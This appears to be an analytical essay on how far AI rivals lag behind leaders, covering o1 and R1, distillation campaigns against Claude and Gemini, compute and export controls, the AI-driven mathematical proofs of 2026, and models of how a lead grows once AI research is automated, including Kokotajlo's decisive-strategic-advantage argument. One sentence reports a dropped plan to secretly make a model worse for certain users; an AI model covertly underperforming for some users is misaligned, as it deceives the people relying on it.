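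Newspapers often report the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. These percentages are a poor guide to how many months behind China is. Kimi K3 was also about 3 percent below the best American model on Epoch's index when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, but American companies had passed its score more than four months earlier.

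### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

R1 is the best-documented case of a rival matching a new method that its inventor had tried to keep secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models began answering at once, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning first, in which it could correct mistakes and try another approach. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 averaged 74 percent, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

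OpenAI published graphs in which o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so rivals knew that reinforcement learning had worked. But OpenAI did not publish the training method. It also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so rivals could not train their own models on the full reasoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund, put a preview of a similar model online on 20 November. It released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

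The training started from V3, DeepSeek's ordinary language model, and used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. V3 wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward *r*, which was higher if it was correct. DeepSeek then calculated

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *d*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *d* is its standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 answers out of 16 are correct. Then *m* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. Training makes the reasoning behind answers with a positive *A* more likely and the rest less likely.

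This stage used no human examples of reasoning, yet it raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek then added worked examples and further rounds of training, mainly to make the reasoning easier to read. R1 scored 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the December version of o1.

DeepSeek's lag could be anything from one month to more than a year, depending on the starting point and on what counts as a match.

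| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preview of o1 | DeepSeek's preview | 69 days |
| OpenAI's preview of o1 | R1 | 130 days |
| Finished o1 available to developers | R1, equal on the AIME | 34 days |
| Finished o1 available to developers | First open-weight model with an equal Epoch score | 220 days |
| First press reports of OpenAI's Q* project | R1 | about 14 months |

Q* was an OpenAI research project that could solve simple mathematics problems by November 2023, according to Reuters, and later reports linked it to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had the main idea for over a year before anyone else published a comparable model. Most of that time passed before OpenAI released o1 and showed that the method worked. Rivals then needed only a few months to produce comparable models.

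DeepSeek had already published its formula for *A* in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. R1 was therefore partly parallel work, like the second transistor in Paris, and DeepSeek might have developed it without o1, though probably later.

DeepSeek says the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $294,000 in computing and V3's main training run about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of chips. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as rivaling o1 at one thirtieth of the cost.

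### Distillation

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In its paper, DeepSeek compared distillation with independent discovery by training the same smaller Alibaba model both ways. The version trained on 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1, scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, while the version trained by reinforcement learning without R1's help scored 47 percent.

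OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages used to train V3 contained some text from OpenAI models. Outsiders can't check either account without DeepSeek's training data.

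In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google reported a smaller campaign the same month, with more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

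Anthropic competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for stricter limits on chip exports, so it had a reason to stress the threat. Judging by its numbers, distillation seems to have mattered more to some companies than to others. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude were 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the Alibaba model. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth as many as those examples, so Claude is unlikely to have been the main source of DeepSeek's progress.

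Companies have tried to make distillation harder. Osmani, a software engineer, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter against it and did not publish how the filter works, since attackers could use the details. Anthropic had also planned to secretly make the model worse for people using it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan in June 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*.

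Distillation can start only once the imitator has access to the original model. It can therefore help imitators catch up sooner after a release, but it can't help them copy what a company is still developing or using only internally.

### Staff, theft and open weights

Employees who leave a company take many of its ideas with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was the first company to match GPT-4. In 2025 OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines. By July 2026 it had a model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier.

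Meta recruited several of OpenAI's leading researchers in the summer of 2025, including people who had worked on GPT-4 and o1. Meta's best model had been almost 12 points behind the top of Epoch's index in April 2025, and a year later its Muse Spark was 6 points behind. Meta had also spent heavily on computing power, so the new staff can't account for all of the improvement. None of these moves let a company overtake its rivals by a wide margin, perhaps because every leading company was both losing and hiring people.

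Some information has leaked through theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. Finished models can leak too. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model's abilities at once, without the engineering it would still need to do if it had only stolen documents.

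Several companies now give away their models' weights. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) explains that Moonshot had a practical reason to do so. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Once other organisations had the weights, they could run the model on their own computers. They could also modify it, or use its outputs to train their own models without having to get past anyone's filters.

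In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Very many people therefore get access to a given level of ability soon after a few companies reach it. But published weights don't include the training data or the methods, so users can have an excellent model and still be unable to build its successor.

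### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the largest American cloud companies together owned more than 60 percent. In a March 2025 sample of large AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity and China had about 15 percent. These national shares are rough because the sample covered only a fraction of the world's machines.

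Matching a rival's computing power has become more expensive. The largest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending after GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and demand for AI output still seemed to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which compete with them in AI. Owning the most chips has not guaranteed a lead, since Google, which owns the most, had the top score only 3 percent of the time.

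Matching an existing model takes much less computing than developing the original. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months later, DeepSeek matched its score with an updated R1 that took 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about an eighth as many. Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4 after six and a half months with roughly 1/86 of the computing, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

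The imitators Mansfield studied in the 1970s spent about 65 percent as much as the innovators. The AI figures leave out salaries and experiments, so the comparison isn't exact. General progress in methods explains only a little of the difference in computing between Claude and R1. Even if methods became four times as efficient every year, three months of progress would reduce the computing needed by about 30 percent. DeepSeek probably gained more from an efficient design, and the leading companies may have used computing for abilities that the index doesn't measure.

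The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original rules, but the US banned its export to China a year after introducing them. Some Chinese companies have since moved to domestic chips. Buteau summarises a report that the delivery company Meituan and others were training trillion-parameter models entirely on Chinese hardware.

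So the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following within months. They may have kept those companies from leading, because the first company to reach a new level needs far more computing power than the companies that follow. A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model, as Moonshot found. A shortage would matter even more to a company that wanted to run many thousands of AI researchers at once.

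### What the rankings leave out

Public rankings date an ability from a model's release, although the company may have had the model for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3's results in December 2024, but the public could not use the model until April 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations.

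The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. For example, if a follower releases a matching model four months after the leader, but the leader held its model back for six months and the follower for one, the follower was nine months behind. Companies that publish their weights tend to release models soon after finishing them, so the usual figures probably understate how far behind these companies are.

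Governments can also interrupt access to models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos from all users in June 2026 during a dispute with the US government over the models' safeguards. Fable 5 returned with stricter filters after a suspension tied to export controls, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*. During such a suspension, the public loses access to a model that its developer still has.

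Rankings may overstate how good the followers' models are for another reason. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. In April 2025, Meta entered a popular contest, in which users vote on answers, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. That version came second, while the one Meta released came 32nd.

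Kimi K3 received similarly mixed results. On the benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could cut the gap with the United States to weeks. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which was a strong result but a longer gap than those analysts suggested.

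Lags also tend to be longer in specialised skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in understanding photographs of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

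A single ranking may not show who is ahead in each field. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September 2026 because of its record score in mathematics, but Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 was three points better at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol still produced better-presented work than GPT-6 Astra on long office projects. In November GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new test of valuable professional work, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) still judged it bad at software engineering. A company far ahead of the rest would probably have led in all of these fields.

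A high score can also be slow and expensive to obtain. On average, Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's main index (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A lead of a few points on an index may therefore make little difference to a customer, especially if a rival's model is much cheaper.

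### Revenue is a different kind of lead

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its technical lead shrank from about a year to a few months. Customers stayed for reasons besides the quality of its models, such as familiarity with the product and reliable service.

A company with high revenue can also have a low value share, because value share depends on profit. In 2025 OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, and much of that spending went on computing power. DeepSeek made an important contribution to the world's AI research with R1 but kept very little of its value, because anyone could download the model for free and most of the benefit went to its users and the companies that ran it for others.

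## Who made the mathematical discoveries of 2026

Discoveries are easier to count in mathematics than from benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do. A mathematical problem stays open until somebody publishes a solution that others can check, and AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

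We can usually tell who solved a famous problem, but famous problems are only a small part of mathematics. METR noted in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure.

### Dividing up the credit

OpenAI released the largest batch, 722 papers on 372 open problems, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days, it withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

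The batch included 90 (18 percent) of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important. If djbinder's top 100 were about equally hard, this release would account for 18 of the 32 solutions, a little over half. This is a rough guess because the lists differ and the 100 most famous problems may be harder than the next 400.

A second estimate comes from twelve results that attracted attention between June and November. The table credits whoever announced each one.

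| Result | Announced in 2026 | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Fast parallel method for pairing off two groups (bipartite matching) | June | Five academics |
| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on network flows, false | 23 July | Dmitry Rybin, using AI |
| Maxwell conjecture on electric charges, false | 30 July | Philip Marathon, using AI |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668, a special grid of +1s and −1s | August | Anthropic |
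| Unique Games Conjecture, on the limits of approximate solutions | 6 October | OpenAI |
| First large step towards the Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, on which equations have solutions | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, false | 26 October | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | by 4 November | OpenAI |
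| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| Faster method for finding the cheapest network that links a set of points | 23 November | Three academics, using GPT-6.2 Astra |

If OpenAI and Anthropic split the credit equally for the two results they both reached, OpenAI has five of the twelve, Anthropic has three and outsiders have four. Mathematicians seem to have reached only the bipartite matching result without AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, credited it to its five authors and did not mention AI.

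The totals depend on how credit is assigned. The three academics behind the network method wrote that AI had "entirely generated" their main ideas. If credit goes to the model's developer instead of its users, OpenAI has six of the twelve discoveries. The Hadamard matrix is hard to classify. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* lists it as solved by AI, but the Anthropic researcher who reported it credited three people as well as Claude. Epoch has since added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by closely directing an AI.

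Under either rule, OpenAI produced about half of these results, and the two companies together produced between two thirds and three quarters. The sample is small and probably favours companies whose announcements make the news. It also leaves out Google DeepMind, whose AlphaProof Nexus system settled nine of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But these shares are far larger than the Bell System's roughly 1 percent of American patents.

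### Why outsiders found fewer of them

People outside the AI companies did much of the early work, using public models. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped people solve around 50 Erdős problems by late March. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the most impressive results came from inside the AI companies.

Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Many university departments could have paid that, but nobody outside OpenAI had the model. Each of the October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which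 Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

A public model with a modest budget solves some hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 for each of 68 Erdős problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent). This rate is lower than OpenAI's, but Bloom had picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August. The network method is better evidence of what outsiders can do with a strong model, because it started from a model that anyone could pay to use.

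### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method of solving it needs at least about

2<sup>*cn*</sup>

steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In other words, adding a fixed number of variables always doubles the work. OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slightly slower than *n*. The number of extra variables it takes to double the work therefore keeps rising, and the hypothesis is false.

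OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. By Anthropic's account, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published. If so, Anthropic can't have got the idea from OpenAI's paper. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described another.

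### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant and the permanent are numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both are sums of the same products, except that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Under his conjecture, as the grid's width *n* grows, the number of additions and multiplications required eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP.

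Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least about

*e*<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

operations, for some constant *c*, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals *e*<sup>*k* log *n*</sup>, any power of the logarithm above 1 is enough to beat every fixed *k*. Anthropic's result is the stronger of the two.

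新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the two releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Anthropic's proof in that time. OpenAI's proof gives a different bound and came with 440,000 lines of code, compared with Anthropic's 73,000, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reports that they differ at some key steps.

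### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a simple estimate by little more than √*x*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

OpenAI had come closest among the other companies. One of its October papers proved that the error is at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. For primes up to 10<sup>16</sup>, ignoring smaller factors, that allows an error of 100 trillion, whereas the full hypothesis allows 100 million. But nobody had proved a bound of this kind before, and the mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving it without the full hypothesis. OpenAI published the paper more than six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, so he and Claude could have drawn on it.

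A mathematician working without AI may have proved the Riemann Hypothesis before AI did. In a comment on Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Noah Snyder linked to an announcement about Alessandro Masullo and asked whether a human had found a proof several months earlier, in about 2 percent as many pages. If Masullo's proof is correct, the best-known AI discovery of the year was not the first proof.

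### The long record of simultaneous discovery

Scientists and inventors have often reached the same result separately. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including the discovery of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton described a study of 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and two had nine. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) and concluded that almost all had several nearly simultaneous inventors. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Lemley found that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident in the laboratory.

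When earlier work has brought the last step of a discovery within reach of anyone who knows the field, two people are much more likely to make it within months of each other, even after centuries in which nobody had. This would seldom happen if discoveries depended mainly on rare individual genius. In January 1939, for example, three physicists separately realised that fission might cause a chain reaction, just after hearing that fission had been discovered.

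Lists of this kind can't show what fraction of discoveries are simultaneous, because they leave out the rest. They also count some discoveries as the same although they were years apart or differed in important ways. Merton replied to the first problem that many discoveries are solitary only because other scientists working on them stopped when they saw the result in print. The same may be true of the Riemann hypothesis, since a company that was a month from its own proof on 20 November would have had little reason to finish it.

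AI companies have even more knowledge in common than most rival inventors, because their models learn from much the same published mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

But mathematicians had access to the same literature and had failed to settle VP ≠ VNP for 47 years. Both proofs end with diagonalisation, a method from the nineteenth century. The main change in 2026 was that two companies had models that could find the rest of the argument. Pairs of AI discoveries are therefore evidence of shared knowledge of how to build AI as well as shared mathematics. They are consistent with the lags of a few months between the leading companies' models. In the spring, researchers also obtained solutions to one open problem about hypergraphs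 from Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models.

### Did the companies find them independently?

A simple calculation shows how much the timing can tell us. Suppose two companies are working on a problem and each, however long it has already spent, can expect to need another 30 days. Once one has succeeded, the chance that the other succeeds within *t* days is

1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/30</sup>.

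The chance of a gap as short as 3 hours and 47 minutes is about half a percent, so that timing is almost certainly not a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI already had a proof and published it when Anthropic did. The chance is 26 percent for the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of its 3-SAT algorithm and the date on OpenAI's paper, so that gap could easily be a coincidence.

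Companies hold back some finished results. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, almost two weeks before its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the batch containing the proof on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians. In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson wrote on 27 November that he knew of a coming breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking but could not describe it. He added that many earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had turned out to be true.

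If he had heard the rumours, rivals probably had too. A rumour that someone has settled a problem gives others reason to put more resources into it, much as the bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to put more into its own bomb project. The rumour may also reveal whether the answer is yes or no, so rivals don't try to prove the wrong one. Two proofs with different details can therefore be less independent than they look.

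Published results help others even more. After an AI system solved one of Erdős's problems, human researchers adapted its technique and disproved another major conjecture within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Such spillovers make discoveries cluster in time even when the second depends on the first.

Simultaneous discovery can also happen when research is highly concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, so neither had a monopoly on it, but both companies are in San Francisco and nobody else had a proof. Although everyone now has access to the theorem, these two companies still have most of the ability to produce the next one.

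### Why theorems spread faster than training methods

A company gets credit for a theorem only by publishing the proof, and anyone who can read or run the proof can then use the result. O'Donnell and Kintali simplified OpenAI's refutation in two days. Alpöge's first proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version appeared five days later.

The companies have been much less open about how they find proofs. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 October results, with a summary of the model's attempts at them. Mathematicians can build on all of the theorems but can't repeat most of the searches. Training methods are even easier to keep private, because customers will pay for a good model without knowing how the company made it. A company can even use published theorems to advertise methods it keeps secret.

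Some mathematics is worth keeping secret too. A way to break a widely used code is most valuable to an attacker while nobody else knows about it, and an algorithm that made AI training much cheaper would be worth more to its inventor if rivals didn't have it. The published results of 2026 therefore leave out whatever the companies had the strongest reasons to withhold, and outsiders can't tell how much that is.

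## What happens to a lead when AI research is automated

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their theorems but keep most of what they know about building AI private. If AI systems took over this research, it might become many times faster at one company. That company's share of the world's AI progress would depend on the size of the speed-up and how soon rivals copied it or found it themselves.

### Five laboratories

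Suppose each laboratory can use every result it has produced, plus some of everyone else's after a delay. Let *K<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the number of results that laboratory *i* has produced by month *t*, *θ* the fraction that ever reaches other laboratories, and *L* the number of months this takes. The results that laboratory *i* can use are

*A<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = *K<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + *θ* Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *K<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − *L*),

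and it produces new ones at the rate

*s<sub>i</sub>* *A<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is its research speed. The exponent *β* is 0 if old results don't help anyone find new ones, and 1 if a laboratory with twice as many usable results works twice as fast.

The arithmetic is easiest when *β* is 0. Five equal laboratories each produce one result a month. One of them automates its research and becomes ten times as fast, and the other four do the same *L* months later. Over twelve months the leader produces 120 results and each follower produces *L* + 10(12 − *L*), so the leader's share is

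120 / (600 − 36*L*).

The table also shows a leader that becomes only twice as fast.

| Lag before the others speed up | Leader's share, tenfold speed-up | Leader's share, twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 percent | 22 percent |
| 6 months | 31 percent | 25 percent |
| 9 months | 43 percent | 29 percent |
| 10 months | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 12 months or more | 71 percent | 33 percent |

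With a lag of three months, about the usual gap between leading AI companies since 2023, the leader's share of output is hardly more than the fifth it started with. Its share passes half only if the lag exceeds ten months. A bigger speed-up barely reduces the lag required, because the followers get the speed-up too. Even if research became a thousand times as fast, the lag would have to exceed nine months. A leader that is only twice as fast can't reach half however long the lag, because four laboratories working at normal speed together produce twice as much as it does.

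These figures assume that the laboratories start equal, that the speed-up comes all at once and that no two laboratories find the same result. They also depend on the period measured, because during the lag the leader produces 10 of every 14 results, or 71 percent. A three-month lag would therefore be enough if three months of fast research decided the outcome.

The most important assumption is that the leader speeds up only once. If it found another tenfold improvement each time the others copied the last one, it would stay at 71 percent indefinitely. Yudkowsky expected something like this, because an AI that improved itself would be better at finding the next improvement.

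Letting old results help with new ones (*β* = 1) has a less obvious effect. Suppose the laboratories start with 100 shared results. Each month a laboratory produces new results equal to 1 percent of those it can use, or 10 percent once it has automated, and everything reaches the others after the lag. The leader's share over the year is 22 percent with a three-month lag and 52 percent with a nine-month lag. The lag matters because most of the results come late in the year. Followers three months behind have automated by then, whereas a nine-month lag gives the leader most of the year to build on its own discoveries.

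Here too, a laboratory's share of production differs from its access to results. In the simpler version with a three-month lag, the leader has 30 private results after three months and each follower has 3. That gap of 27 is more than all five laboratories together used to produce in five months. The gap disappears by month six if every result eventually gets out.

### What a six-month lead is worth

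If AI research becomes ten times as fast and rivals still need six months to catch up, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the earlier pace.

Copying may also speed up. If it too becomes ten times as fast, the lag falls to about 18 days and the lead is again worth six months of progress at the earlier pace. If copying becomes only three times as fast, the lag is two months and the lead is worth 20 months of such progress.

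Kokotajlo used this kind of conversion in 2019 to argue that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a much shorter lead should be enough.

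He imagined the leading company's advantage shrinking to six months, and equated this with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. His figures imply progress 30 to 300 times as fast, which may be what he expected by that stage.

### Hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo proposed this model in response to Hanson's condition that a project must innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project can either publish or hoard its discoveries, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If it also discovers things slightly faster than the runner-up, its advantage grows.

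He named three ways a hoarded idea gets out: leaks, spying, and the sale of products that others can copy. If research sped up 10 to 100 times, he did not expect leaks and spying to become that much more common, since people would still run the companies and governments. He also did not expect much more pressure to sell. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company covered its losses of roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought the leading companies might "go quiet", and put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

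The claim about money is weaker than the claim about leaks, because a company can keep its methods secret and still sell the use of its models, as AI companies do now. Revenue does matter when AI makes the economy grow very fast. Companies that sell their technology can then reinvest enormous sums, and an investor who could afford the largest project one year might be unable to match them two years later.

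Kokotajlo also thought that uniting the other projects against the leader would be harder than forming a trade bloc, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He argued that a coalition that did succeed would in effect be a single project, and could gain the decisive advantage itself.

### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months later, Kokotajlo decided his argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, the second three seconds behind the first. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds.

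Real projects also use public ideas. If the leader takes 90 percent of its new ideas from the public stock, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that speed up the follower equally. The leader still gets a little further ahead, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position shrinks a great deal.

Suppose two projects each gain about one idea a month, and the leader is 36 ideas, or three years, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. Each month the leader gains 9 public ideas and 1 private one, while the follower gains the same 9 public ideas and 0.9 private ones. After two years the leader is 38.4 ideas ahead, but the follower, gaining 9.9 ideas a month, can cover that distance in less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during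 the twentieth century.

A reader asked whether power over rivals depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought ideas might well be the better measure. In the example, the leader's advantage in ideas never shrank, but the leader gained 240 ideas in those two years, so 38 became a much smaller part of what it knew. A 38-idea lead could be decisive if one of the ideas were a new weapon, but would matter much less if they were all small gains in efficiency.

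The correction also depends on the 90 percent figure, which automation could change. In the five-laboratory model, each laboratory produces a fifth of the new results before anyone automates. During the lag, the leader produces 71 percent, so it relies much less on the others. Kokotajlo still thinks that leads long enough to be decisive are fairly common, but he no longer thinks that a lead tends to last by default.

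### Outgrowing the world economy

A lead in AI could also become a lead in economic output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his ideas tentative and leaves out the possibility that others would use force to stop the leading country.

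Economies now grow at roughly steady percentage rates, so a country that produces eight times as much as another continues to do so. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. He illustrates this with

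*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so larger economies grow faster. If one economy starts out eight times as large as another, then by the time it has grown tenfold the smaller one has grown by only 13 percent, and it is 71 times as large. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

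Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while other countries kept trading with each other, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to gain by cutting itself off.

Davidson thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI. He points to an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. From 1700, however, Britain's share only about tripled. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce half of the world total, which is exactly the threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

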